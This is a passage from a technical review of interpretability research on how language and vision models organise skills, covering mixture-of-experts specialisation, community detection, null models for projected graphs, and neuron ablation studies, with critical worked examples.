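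Depth is more informative when two tasks share an unusual distribution of units across layers. If mathematics and code both had many units in layers 5 and 23 while other tasks did not, this would be some evidence that the two are related.

### Separate branches in vision networks

Some vision networks have branches that process the same image separately for some of their layers. The best-known early case is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split it into two halves to fit it on two graphics processors, and the halves exchanged information only at certain layers. In the first layer, one half learned filters that mostly ignored colour, and the other learned mostly colour filters. This happened in every training run, although which half learned the colour filters could vary.

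*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, Distill, 2021) describes the same tendency in AlexNet and later vision networks, where related features gather in the same branch. The branches have separate connections, so it is clear which features share a branch. Experts are also separate branches, but each token uses only a few of them.

### How routing works

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies a token's activation vector by one weight vector per expert, which gives each expert a score $h_i$. It turns the scores into probabilities and keeps only the $k$ highest. The output is a weighted sum over the set $T$ of selected experts:

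$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k = 2$, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to 1.

Experts, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily. Mathematics and code can share expert 12, but if mathematics uses expert 12 and code uses expert 13, the adjacent numbers don't mean that the two capabilities are close together. Distance between experts has to be measured another way, such as by how often the router selects them for the same token.

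Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which stops the router from sending nearly everything to a few experts. The penalty can also reduce specialisation. If training computes it over only a few documents at a time, and one of them is a long medical article, the router has to spread that article's tokens over many experts to keep the load even, which makes it less likely that any one expert will specialise in medicine.

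### Training experts to specialise by subject

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each layer had 128 experts, eight of which were active per token. One model used ordinary routing. The other, called EMO, restricted all the tokens in a document to a common pool of experts.

To form the pool, the router averages its probabilities over the document's tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages. It then sets the other experts' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a token has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for experts A, B, C and D, but A is outside the document's pool. The remaining probabilities become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so the token uses B even though A had the highest original probability. During training, $d$ varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work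 with pools of different sizes. The load-balancing penalty is calculated over many documents, which lets different documents use different experts.

Wang, Bhagia and Min then grouped tokens by their routing probabilities. In the ordinary model, the groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. In EMO, they corresponded to subjects, such as health or US politics. Across 24 kinds of web page, the average routings for two different kinds of page usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO. Both models showed little separation by subject in early layers and more in later ones.

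The training rule encourages tokens from one document to use the same experts, which explains part of this result. However, the rule does not require two documents about health to use the same pool. The model learned that grouping without subject labels.

When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to each subject, EMO's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model's by about 10. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 higher on the fifth, so the separation may slightly reduce performance.

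In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined the activation vectors that routers receive in models that process both text and images. A text token's nearest neighbours shared its part of speech more often than its source dataset. For pieces of images, nearest neighbours shared a dataset more often than a colour or a position in the image. The datasets included medical scans, diagrams and satellite pictures.

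In the same study, related types of object tended to share experts. Across 19,900 pairs of object classes, distance in meaning had a correlation of −0.38 with overlap in experts, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap. Jellyfish and sea slugs used similar experts although they look quite different.

### One expert, many topics

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) asked whether the inputs that an expert receives are related. They studied two models with ordinary routing, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They generated a description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics.

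An expert's features would all fall into one group if it served a single topic, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were random and the groups equally large. In the deepest layers tested, they fell into an average of 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert responded both to C++ preprocessor commands and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts serve many small, unrelated topics, with some common theme.

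Neither reference point is quite right, though. A medical expert could have features for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration, which might count as three of the 50 topics, so a specialist in a broad subject need not score 1. The random figure is also too high if some topics are much larger than others. For example, if ten topics contained 80% of the features, 20 random features would fall into only about 12 groups, close to the real result. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a better baseline. The evidence that experts cover many topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that those topics share a theme.

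Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a router might mix subjects. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert's neurons without much interference, and load balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts.

### Specialisation of input and output

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue instead that most experts perform narrow tasks and do not represent whole subjects. They asked a language model to describe an expert in one sentence, based on 20 passages where the expert had its largest effect on the activation vector and the words it promoted there. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another, in an earlier layer, handles patents and legal documents.

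They also measured specialisation without descriptions. They divided the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar tokens. For each expert, they compared the mix of tokens that it received with the average mix for its layer, and did the same for the tokens that its output promoted. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

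The divergence is 0 if the mixes $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If a layer's tokens are split evenly between two groups and one expert's tokens are split 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.15.

In OLMoE, experts specialise in the input they receive from the early layers onwards, and more strongly in the middle layers. Their specialisation in the words they promote rises sharply in late layers. An expert can therefore receive quite general text and still promote a narrow set of words, which routing alone would not reveal. The output scores for early layers are unreliable because activations there do not yet translate well into words.

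Herbst and colleagues found the highest output scores with 5,000 groups, and take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But the score is a divergence, which can never fall when groups are divided more finely, so a higher score with 5,000 groups than with 10 is almost guaranteed. The size of the gap is more informative, because an expert that promoted all biology words in their usual proportions would score about the same at both levels. The large gap in late layers therefore suggests that experts promote some words within a subject more than others.

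### Mixed experts with preferences

The neurons inside an expert may specialise even if the expert as a whole does not. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models. They used nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, some in more than one format. They scored neuron $i$ of expert $e$ by

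$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left(p_t\, a_t\right)^2}$$

where $a_t$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p_t$ is the router's weight for the expert and $w$ is the neuron's outgoing weight vector.

One study selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group of text. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Format also affected the overlap, as multiple-choice and free-response texts on the same subject shared only about 35% on average over several cutoffs.

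Next, Zhou and colleagues took the neurons selected for only one group of text and looked for experts where a group's share of these neurons was higher than in the layer as a whole. If 10% of these neurons in a layer belong to mathematics, but 30% of those in one expert do, that expert is enriched for mathematics by a factor of three. On new text, they compared the share of a domain's token assignments that went to its enriched experts with the share of other domains' assignments that went to the same experts.

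| Model | Share of experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons in those experts | Extra share of own domain's traffic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 83.1% | 26.01 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 83.4% | 20.71 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1% | 83.3% | 19.61 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 83.0% | 19.19 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.5% | 72.4% | 13.51 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23.3% | 66.4% | 3.65 |

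These figures mean that an average expert is enriched for one or two of the nine groups of text. Experts specialise to some degree, but they also contain neurons for other subjects, and the specialisation is slight in the oldest Qwen model.

Part of the link between neurons and routing comes from how the score is calculated. A neuron's importance for mathematics rises whenever the router sends its expert more mathematics, even if the neuron responds equally to every subject. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after dividing each score by the number of tokens its expert received. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67, depending on the model, to 0.16–0.38. It remained positive in every model, so the association is real but weaker than it appears in the table.

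The importance of individual neurons within experts also keeps changing after the experts' overall importance has mostly settled. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's initial training, the median rank correlation of importance was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. The small changes added up, so the correlation for neurons between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34.

### Which findings conflict

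Ordinary models can route by word type and still have the domain preferences that Zhou and colleagues report. Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered individual tokens. Clustering picks out the strongest pattern, which in their ordinary model was word type. Zhou and colleagues added up the routing over many tokens from each domain. Prepositions occur in every domain, so their effect largely cancels out and weaker preferences become visible. When Zhou and colleagues compared only token types that occur in all the domains, most of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain it.

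An expert can also have a topic preference and still serve many topics. It can receive twice as much medical text as the other experts in its layer, even if most of the text it processes is about other subjects. The EMO results show what a different training method can produce, so they don't contradict the findings about ordinary models.

Lasy and colleagues disagree more substantially with Herbst and colleagues, because both groups studied OLMoE and differ on whether one narrow role can describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues tested each description on ten passages where the expert was active and ten where it was not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Lasy and colleagues tested the same method on 15 passages where the expert was active and 85 where it was not, and the average F1 for OLMoE was 0.31. Their own method, which describes an expert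 by a list of features, scored 0.60.

These scores aren't directly comparable. Always answering "active" would give an F1 of 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second. The active passages also differed, because Herbst and colleagues used those where the expert had its strongest effects, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage in which the router selected it. If an expert has its strongest effects when closing brackets, passages of that kind might dominate the first set, while the second might also cover dozens of other topics.

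Sampling passages at random and weighting each by the size of the expert's effect would show how much of its total contribution the narrow role explains. "A bracket expert" would be a fair description if closing brackets accounted for 80% of that contribution, despite the other topics, but at 10% it would describe only the expert's most conspicuous behaviour.

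## What a connected structure of related skills would be

Shared neurons, layers and experts show how one skill relates to another. Some researchers go further and describe all of a model's skills as a connected structure, such as a network of communities. "Connected" can mean at least four things, and ablation should have a different effect in each case:

| Structure | Example | Expected effect of ablation |
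|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Arithmetic and French use different units | Ablating arithmetic units harms only arithmetic |
| Groups joined by bridges | Arithmetic and programming share a few units that read digits | Ablating most arithmetic units harms only arithmetic, but ablating the shared ones harms both |
| Hierarchy | Multiplication relies on the units for addition | Ablating addition units harms both skills, but ablating the units that only multiplication uses leaves addition intact |
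| Continuum | In a series from counting to algebra, each skill shares many units with the next | Ablating one skill's units harms the nearest skills most, and the harm fades gradually along the series |

Overlap alone can't reveal a hierarchy, because the first skill's overlap with the second is the same as the second's with the first. Suppose addition uses 100 units, and multiplication uses those 100 plus 50 more. Their Jaccard coefficient is 100/150, or 0.67. Two skills with 100 units each, 80 of them shared, also have a coefficient of 0.67 (80/120), although neither skill contains the other. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ablate the units that only one skill uses and test both skills.

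The order in which a network learns its skills is weaker evidence of a hierarchy. In a version of their parity task, Michaud and colleagues used four simple skills, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd or even. A composite skill was to do the same for all 16 bits. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers trained on all five skills, 27 learned the composite one. None of the 40 trained on the composite skill alone learned it within two billion examples.

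The networks may compute the four simple answers in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second. But 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite skill, though more slowly, so one skill can apparently help a network learn another without becoming a component of it.

### How the cutoff changes the number of groups

A common way to draw a structure of skills is to link two skills if their overlap reaches a cutoff. Suppose five skills form a chain, with these invented overlaps and no others:

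- Counting and addition: 0.30
- Addition and algebra: 0.28
- Algebra and Python: 0.12
- Python and JavaScript: 0.27

| Cutoff | Connected groups |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | All five skills together |
| 0.20 | Counting, addition and algebra; Python and JavaScript |
| 0.29 | Counting and addition; the other three skills each alone |

In the same model, mathematics and code form one connected structure with an overlap cutoff of 0.10 and two with a cutoff of 0.20. The cutoff determines whether the link between algebra and Python counts, because their overlap is only 0.12, weaker than the other links. If each skill's set is the top 1% of units, that overlap is still 24 times the chance level of 0.005, so the link is not just noise.

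Skills in a connected group may also be linked only through other skills. For example, counting and JavaScript are in the same group at 0.10 but have no units in common.

Results from real data can be just as sensitive to the cutoff. In the 46-task study, tasks from different domains overlapped by 3.0% on average, so a cutoff of 2% would link a typical cross-domain pair, while a cutoff of 5% would not. Reporting the groups at every cutoff avoids this problem. In the example, the division into mathematics and code holds for every cutoff above 0.12 and up to 0.27, which is more informative than the result at 0.20 alone.

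### Community detection and resolution

Community detection looks for groups using all the links at once, including how strong they are. The most common score is modularity. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) defines it as a sum over pairs of nodes, which is equivalent to this sum over groups:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of the number of links at each of the group's nodes. The score is high if groups contain more links than they would if each node kept its number of links but the links were placed at random. For two triangles joined by one link, making each triangle a group gives 0.36, and putting all six nodes in one group gives 0. Algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden search for the division with the highest score.

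A high modularity score does not prove that a graph has communities. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* cites a demonstration that random graphs can also have fairly high modularity, depending on their size and average number of links. The score should therefore be compared with scores from randomised graphs, as the n-cut was.

Modularity can also hide small groups. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, illustrate this with a ring of cliques, which are groups in which every node links to every other. A single link joins each clique to the next. If each clique has five nodes, modularity keeps them separate in a ring of 20 cliques but merges neighbouring ones in a ring of 30, even though only the size of the rest of the graph has changed. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review, warns that when modularity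 returns a relatively small group, the score doesn't show whether it is a single community or several merged ones.

Traag and colleagues propose a score, the constant Potts model, that replaces the expected number of links with a constant $\gamma$, called the resolution. Two groups stay separate if the density of links between them is below $\gamma$. Two neighbouring cliques of five have one link between them out of a possible 25, a density of 0.04, so they stay separate at any resolution above 0.04, however long the ring is.

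The researcher still has to choose $\gamma$. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008) studied a related method in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* and found no principle for choosing the right value in advance. They doubt that a single setting can find every community when communities vary widely in size.

*Hierarchical community detection benchmark for heterogeneous inter-community connectivity* (2025) reports that no resolution setting works for a graph in which two communities are more densely linked to each other than a third is internally. Suppose the link density is 0.5 within algebra, 0.5 within geometry, 0.3 between the two and 0.2 within poetry. Separating algebra from geometry takes a resolution above 0.3, which is high enough to split poetry. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) tested an adjustable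 version of modularity on realistic artificial graphs with known communities, and often found no setting that recovered them.

These algorithms divide even a continuum into groups, and changing the resolution can produce nested groups in a model that has no hierarchy. Finding communities therefore doesn't show which of the four structures a model has.

### Links created by collapsing a two-part graph

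Many studies record which units matter for which datasets. This gives a bipartite graph, in which every link joins a unit to a dataset. The studies then link any two units that matter for the same dataset, so they infer the links between units rather than observing them.

If one dataset depends on six units, collapsing the graph links every unit to every other, creating 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 links. The six then look like a tight cluster, though nobody has observed a direct relation between any two of them. This is a projection artefact, like a false cluster on a flat map. *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone* (Neal, Domagalski and Sagan, 2021) gives the general number as $d(d-1)/2$ for a node with $d$ links. A dataset that depends on 100 units creates 4,950 links, 330 times as many as a dataset that depends on six, so the least specific datasets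 have the most influence on the collapsed graph.

Counting how many datasets two units share does not solve the problem, because units linked to many datasets share more of them by chance, as *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021) points out. If two units matter for 80 and 70 of 100 datasets, they will share about 56 by chance, so sharing 58 means little. Two units that matter for 10 datasets each would share about one by chance, so sharing five is well above the expected number.

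The remedy is to randomise the two-part graph before collapsing it. The procedure picks two links, say from unit A to dataset 1 and from unit B to dataset 2, and swaps their ends, so that A links to dataset 2 and B to dataset 1. Every unit and dataset keeps its number of links. After many swaps, the procedure collapses the randomised graph and counts the datasets each pair of units shares. Repeating this many times shows how often a pair would share at least as many datasets as it does in the original graph. In the example with six units and one dataset, every randomised graph is identical to the original, so sharing that dataset is never unusual and none of the 15 links between units is kept.

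The randomised graphs should preserve the number of links each dataset has, as well as the number each unit has. Suppose each unit links to 10 of 100 datasets. If every dataset has the same number of links, two units share one dataset on average. If 20 popular datasets receive 80% of the links, the average rises to about 3.3. A researcher who ignored the datasets' popularity would think two units that shared three datasets were related.

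Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, compared four null models on data from genetics, trade and cooking. They show that when links are sparse, this variation in popularity is the main reason the simplest null model gets the expected number wrong. Which links passed validation also depended on the null model.

The full test can be slow. A graph of 224 units has 24,976 pairs, and under Catalano and Mantegna's rule, testing them all at an overall significance level of 0.05 takes about 500,000 randomised graphs. Neal and colleagues recommend a faster approximation that preserves the numbers of links only on average. In their tests, the approximation was slightly conservative but recovered known communities even when the signal was weak.

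### Communities of modules in Llama 2

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, built a graph of this collapsed kind for three related models, Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. Their units are modules, where a module is one of the seven weight matrices in each layer, such as the query matrix of layer 5. They built the graph in four steps:

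1. They listed 53 cognitive skills in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They asked GPT-3.5 which skills each question required, for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.
2. They pruned the model separately for each dataset. A module's importance for the dataset is the share of its weights that survived, scaled down if pruning changed the model's accuracy.
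3. For each skill and module, they multiplied the number of questions in a dataset that need the skill by the module's importance for that dataset, then added up the results over all datasets.
4. They collapsed this graph twice, once to link skills that rely on the same modules and once to link modules that serve the same skills.

They thinned the dense graphs with a random procedure that preserves their main eigenvalue structure. They ran the Louvain algorithm on the modules 100 times and grouped those that often landed in the same community.

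The communities of skills did not match the four categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 at chance level, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning. Bhandari and colleagues contrast this with the human brain, where related skills tend to be in the same regions.

The mismatch may come from how the links between skills were constructed instead of from the models. If every module were equally important for every dataset, the link between two skills would depend only on how many questions needed each one. Reasoning and working memory would then be strongly linked in any model, even though they belong to different categories, because GPT-3.5 often assigned both. The list also includes skills that a written question can hardly test, such as echoic memory, the brief memory of a sound.

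Bhandari and colleagues don't describe a comparison with randomised two-part graphs, which would show how much of the structure comes from frequent skills and widely used modules. They report that the communities of modules differ in their mix of skills (p < 0.05), but some difference is guaranteed because they linked the modules according to those same skills.

Their fine-tuning experiment is a more independent test. They matched each dataset to the community with the most similar mix of skills, then trained only the modules in that community. As a control, they trained the same number of modules of the same types from layers one or two away. Training the matched community changed the weights more than training the control modules did, but accuracy was not significantly better. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

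This is evidence against the idea that a community holds a skill and that training has to reach it there. However, the control modules were so similar in type and depth that the experiment can't show whether type and depth matter. The experiment could also have missed a small advantage. If accuracy was measured on the 100 validation examples set aside, each score has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Finally, fine-tuning shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs that skill.

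### Communities of neurons in Llama 3.1

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoided several of these problems. They started from ten million text prompts instead of a list of skills. For each prompt, they used attribution to find the five neurons in each of the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B that most influenced the predicted next token.

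Shilov and colleagues then linked neurons that often appeared together, correcting for how common each one was. Suppose one neuron appears on 1% of the ten million prompts and another on 0.5%. By chance, the two would appear together on about 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 22, so 700 joint appearances would be about 9 standard deviations above chance. This z-score is the strength of the link. They kept links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five joint appearances. The second condition matters because two very rare neurons can get a very high z-score from a few coincidences.

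This is also a collapsed two-part graph, in which each prompt contributes 150 neurons and therefore 11,175 pairs. Because no prompt contributes more than another, correcting for the popularity of neurons is enough to remove most of the artefact.

They divided the graph with the constant Potts model at six resolutions and pooled the communities. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of new prompts, in a sense defined below, and all six together explained 10.3%. Using 14 resolutions added less than 0.1 percentage points. So in this model, no single resolution yields all the useful communities, but six yield nearly all that the method can find.

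Seventeen neurons were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these neurons "always on" and removed them from the communities, but left them active when testing whether a community is enough by itself.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities by setting neurons to zero at the last token of new prompts. They measured the change in the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

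$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the intervention. A community explains a set of layers on a prompt if it passes three tests:

- Removing the community's neurons from those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all the neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also gives at least 0.7, so the layers matter for the prediction.
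- Keeping only the community and the always-on neurons in those layers gives at most 0.2.

With only two possible tokens, the divergence is 0.71 if the probability of the likelier one falls from 90% to 33%, and 0.19 if it falls from 90% to 63%. A community can therefore count as sufficient even if the prediction becomes noticeably less confident.

Communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7% and at least 12 layers on 3.3%. These explanations are partial because the attention heads and all other layers keep working normally during the tests.

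Some of this coverage arises by chance from trying thousands of groups. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and depths. The real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, more than three times the 2.9% covered by the shuffled ones, but left about 90% unexplained. The model may handle those prompts with many neurons at once, or the method may have missed the relevant groups.

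### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It has six neurons in six layers between layers 2 and 14. When Shilov and colleagues removed it, the model's top prediction for the word after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons gave 3.15, so the model did worse with only the six removed than with nearly all the neurons removed. The remaining neurons seem to push the prediction in the wrong direction when the six are missing.

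The six neurons can partly replace each other. On 100 prompts where the community passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues removed every possible combination and averaged the results:

| Neurons kept, out of six | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
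| None | 4.56 |

Any one of these neurons would appear to do nothing if removed alone, even though the group is essential. Testing the predictions for the four structures therefore requires removing whole groups as well as single units. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The six neurons in the "an" community are connected in that they often influence the same predictions, but each is in a different layer. Shilov and colleagues did not use the weights between neurons to form communities, so their results don't show whether these six also have strong direct connections.

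The communities are also much narrower than skills such as mathematics. A language model sorted the communities found at one resolution into eight classes, and 42% were for common phrases such as "each other", while only 4% were for retrieval and computation. The examples include an addition community with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, and a multiplication community with 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21. Each community was tested separately, so the results don't show whether multiplication relies on addition. At any one resolution, the algorithm puts each neuron in only one community, so it can't identify neurons that link two communities. Ablating each of these two communities and testing both operations would show whether they are separate, share units or form a hierarchy.

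### Functional networks from brain imaging

A method that neuroscientists use on brain scans allows groups to share units. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied independent component analysis to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. The method treats the recorded activity $X$ as a mixture of independent signals $S$:

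$$X = AS$$

The matrix $A$ contains the weight of each signal in each unit's activity. A functional network is the set of units with large weights for one signal, so a unit can belong to several networks. The units here are the output coordinates of each layer's neuron block, and GPT-2 has 9,216 of them.

Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from activity on a large sample of text, then looked for them in activity on other, individual texts. They counted a match when the Jaccard coefficient was above 0.2, because networks above that level looked reasonably similar to the eye. Across four kinds of text, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions among more networks than ten components can capture. The counts are equally consistent with the networks not recurring in the largest model.

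Ablating ten networks in GPT-2 (setting their units to zero) lowered its accuracy at classifying news articles from 86% to 56%, although these networks contained less than 2% of the model's units. Ablating a random 15% of units lowered accuracy only to 85%. In Qwen, ablating ten networks reduced the scores on all seven tests to between 0% and 2%, because the model could no longer write coherent answers.

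Such a complete breakdown is weak evidence of specialised networks. In Liu and colleagues' equations, a unit whose activations are 20 times larger also has weights 20 times larger, so keeping the largest weights favours units with unusually large activations. Removing such units can damage any ability, so a fairer control, as with the language units, would ablate random units with equally large activations.

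Liu and colleagues also removed every unit outside the networks. With the remaining 1,357 units, 15% of the total, GPT-2 classified the sentiment of film reviews as accurately as the intact model. They don't report a comparison with an equally large set of other units. One of the other tests is also uninformative. Qwen scored 69.13% at judging whether sentences are grammatical both before and after the removal, which is the score a model would get by calling every sentence grammatical.

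The effects of ablating single networks differed widely. In GPT-2, ablating a network of 36 units lowered accuracy on the news task to 57%, while ablating one of 37 units lowered it only to 85%. Liu and colleagues give this breakdown only for the news task. Repeating it for their other tasks would show whether the network of 36 units is needed only for classifying news or for every task.

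## Identifying units that serve many domains

Even if a network has separate groups of units for mathematics, grammar and social reasoning, a few units may serve all of them. Researchers call such units hubs, but they use the word for at least five different things:

| Definition | How to find the hubs |
|---|---|
| Degree | Count each unit's links in a graph, or add up their strengths, and take the units with the highest totals |
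| Participation coefficient | Divide the graph into communities and take the units whose links spread most evenly over them |
| Within-community z-score | Take the units with far more links inside their own community than its other members have |
| Selection for several domains | List the top units for each domain separately and keep those that appear on several lists |
| Broad damage | Ablate each unit, test every domain, and keep the units whose removal harms several |

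These definitions can pick out different units, as in this invented example with four communities and four domains:

| What the unit does | Links to each community | Participation coefficient | Domains that select it | Domains its ablation harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to algebraic notation | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to negation | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Promotes option letters such as "A" | 8, 1, 1, 0 | 0.34 | 4 | 0 |
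| Has almost the same large activation on every token | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The notation unit has the most links, but nearly all of them lead to one community. The option-letter unit is on every domain's list because all four tests are multiple choice, yet ablating it has no effect because other units perform the same function. The unit with the large activation has few links because its activity hardly varies, but setting it to zero breaks the model.

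### Links spread over communities

The participation coefficient of unit $i$ is

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{s} \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the unit's number of links and $k_{is}$ is the number that lead to community $s$. A unit with 40 links, ten to each of four communities, has $P = 1 - 4 \times (10/40)^2 = 0.75$. If 37 of the links lead to one community and one to each of the others, $P = 1 - (37^2 + 3)/40^2$, or about 0.14.

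A value of 0.75 sounds high, but random links give nearly the same result. If each link of a unit leads to community $s$ with probability $p_s$, the expected value is

$$E[P] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1 - \sum_s p_s^2\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of links. For 40 links and four equal communities this is 0.975 × 0.75, or about 0.73. The baseline changes with both the unit and the graph. A unit with only four links would average 0.56. If one community holds 70% of the units and the other three hold 10% each, a unit with 40 random links would average 0.47, so a value of 0.6 would be unusually high in that graph and unusually low in the one with equal communities.

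In earlier work on module communities in Llama 2, Bhandari and colleagues report that most modules have a participation coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, and conclude that modules generally have connections across communities. But with equally sized communities and many links per module, random linking would give a coefficient of about 0.67 for three communities, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. These baselines all fall within the reported range, so the reported values are no evidence that modules connect across communities more than they would by chance.

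High values are even less surprising because the graph is dense. Bhandari and colleagues linked modules that serve the same skills, and nearly every module has some importance for every skill, so nearly every pair is linked before they thin the graph. In a complete graph of 224 modules with four equal communities, every module has $P = 0.75$, even though none has a special role.

### Importance within a community

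The z-score compares a unit with the other members of its community:

$$z_i = \frac{k_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $k_i$ usually counts only the unit's links inside its community, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that count across the community's members. If members have 20 internal links on average with a standard deviation of 5, a unit with 30 has a z-score of 2. Used with the participation coefficient, the z-score distinguishes a unit that is central only to its own community (high $z$, low $P$) from one that is also linked to other communities (high $z$, high $P$).

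Bhandari and colleagues define $k_i$ as the module's degree. If that includes links to other communities, a module could get a high z-score without being important in its own community. Their scores run from about −3 to +3 with one pruning method and from −4 to +3 with the other. Among 224 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, the largest is typically about 2.8, so a graph without hubs would produce most of this range. Small communities also limit the score, and in a community of five, no module can have a z-score above 2.

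### Hub neurons in Qwen2.5

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the most dramatic claim about hubs in language models, which they identify by degree. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, they ran texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of "neurons" in a layer. These neurons are the coordinates of the shared activation vector, of which Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896. They averaged the correlations over all the texts and took the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. In both models they examined, nearly 40 of these were also in the top 50 for every individual text. They call this stable set a default network, after the pattern of activity that persists in the human brain across tasks.

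They then disabled 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models by fixing them at zero on every token, and ran MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Disabling random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Disabling those with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%, and disabling hubs did the most damage:

| Model size (parameters) | Loss of accuracy, hubs disabled | Original score if the model fell to 25% |
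|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% | 65% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% | 75% |
| 14 billion | 69.8% | 83% |

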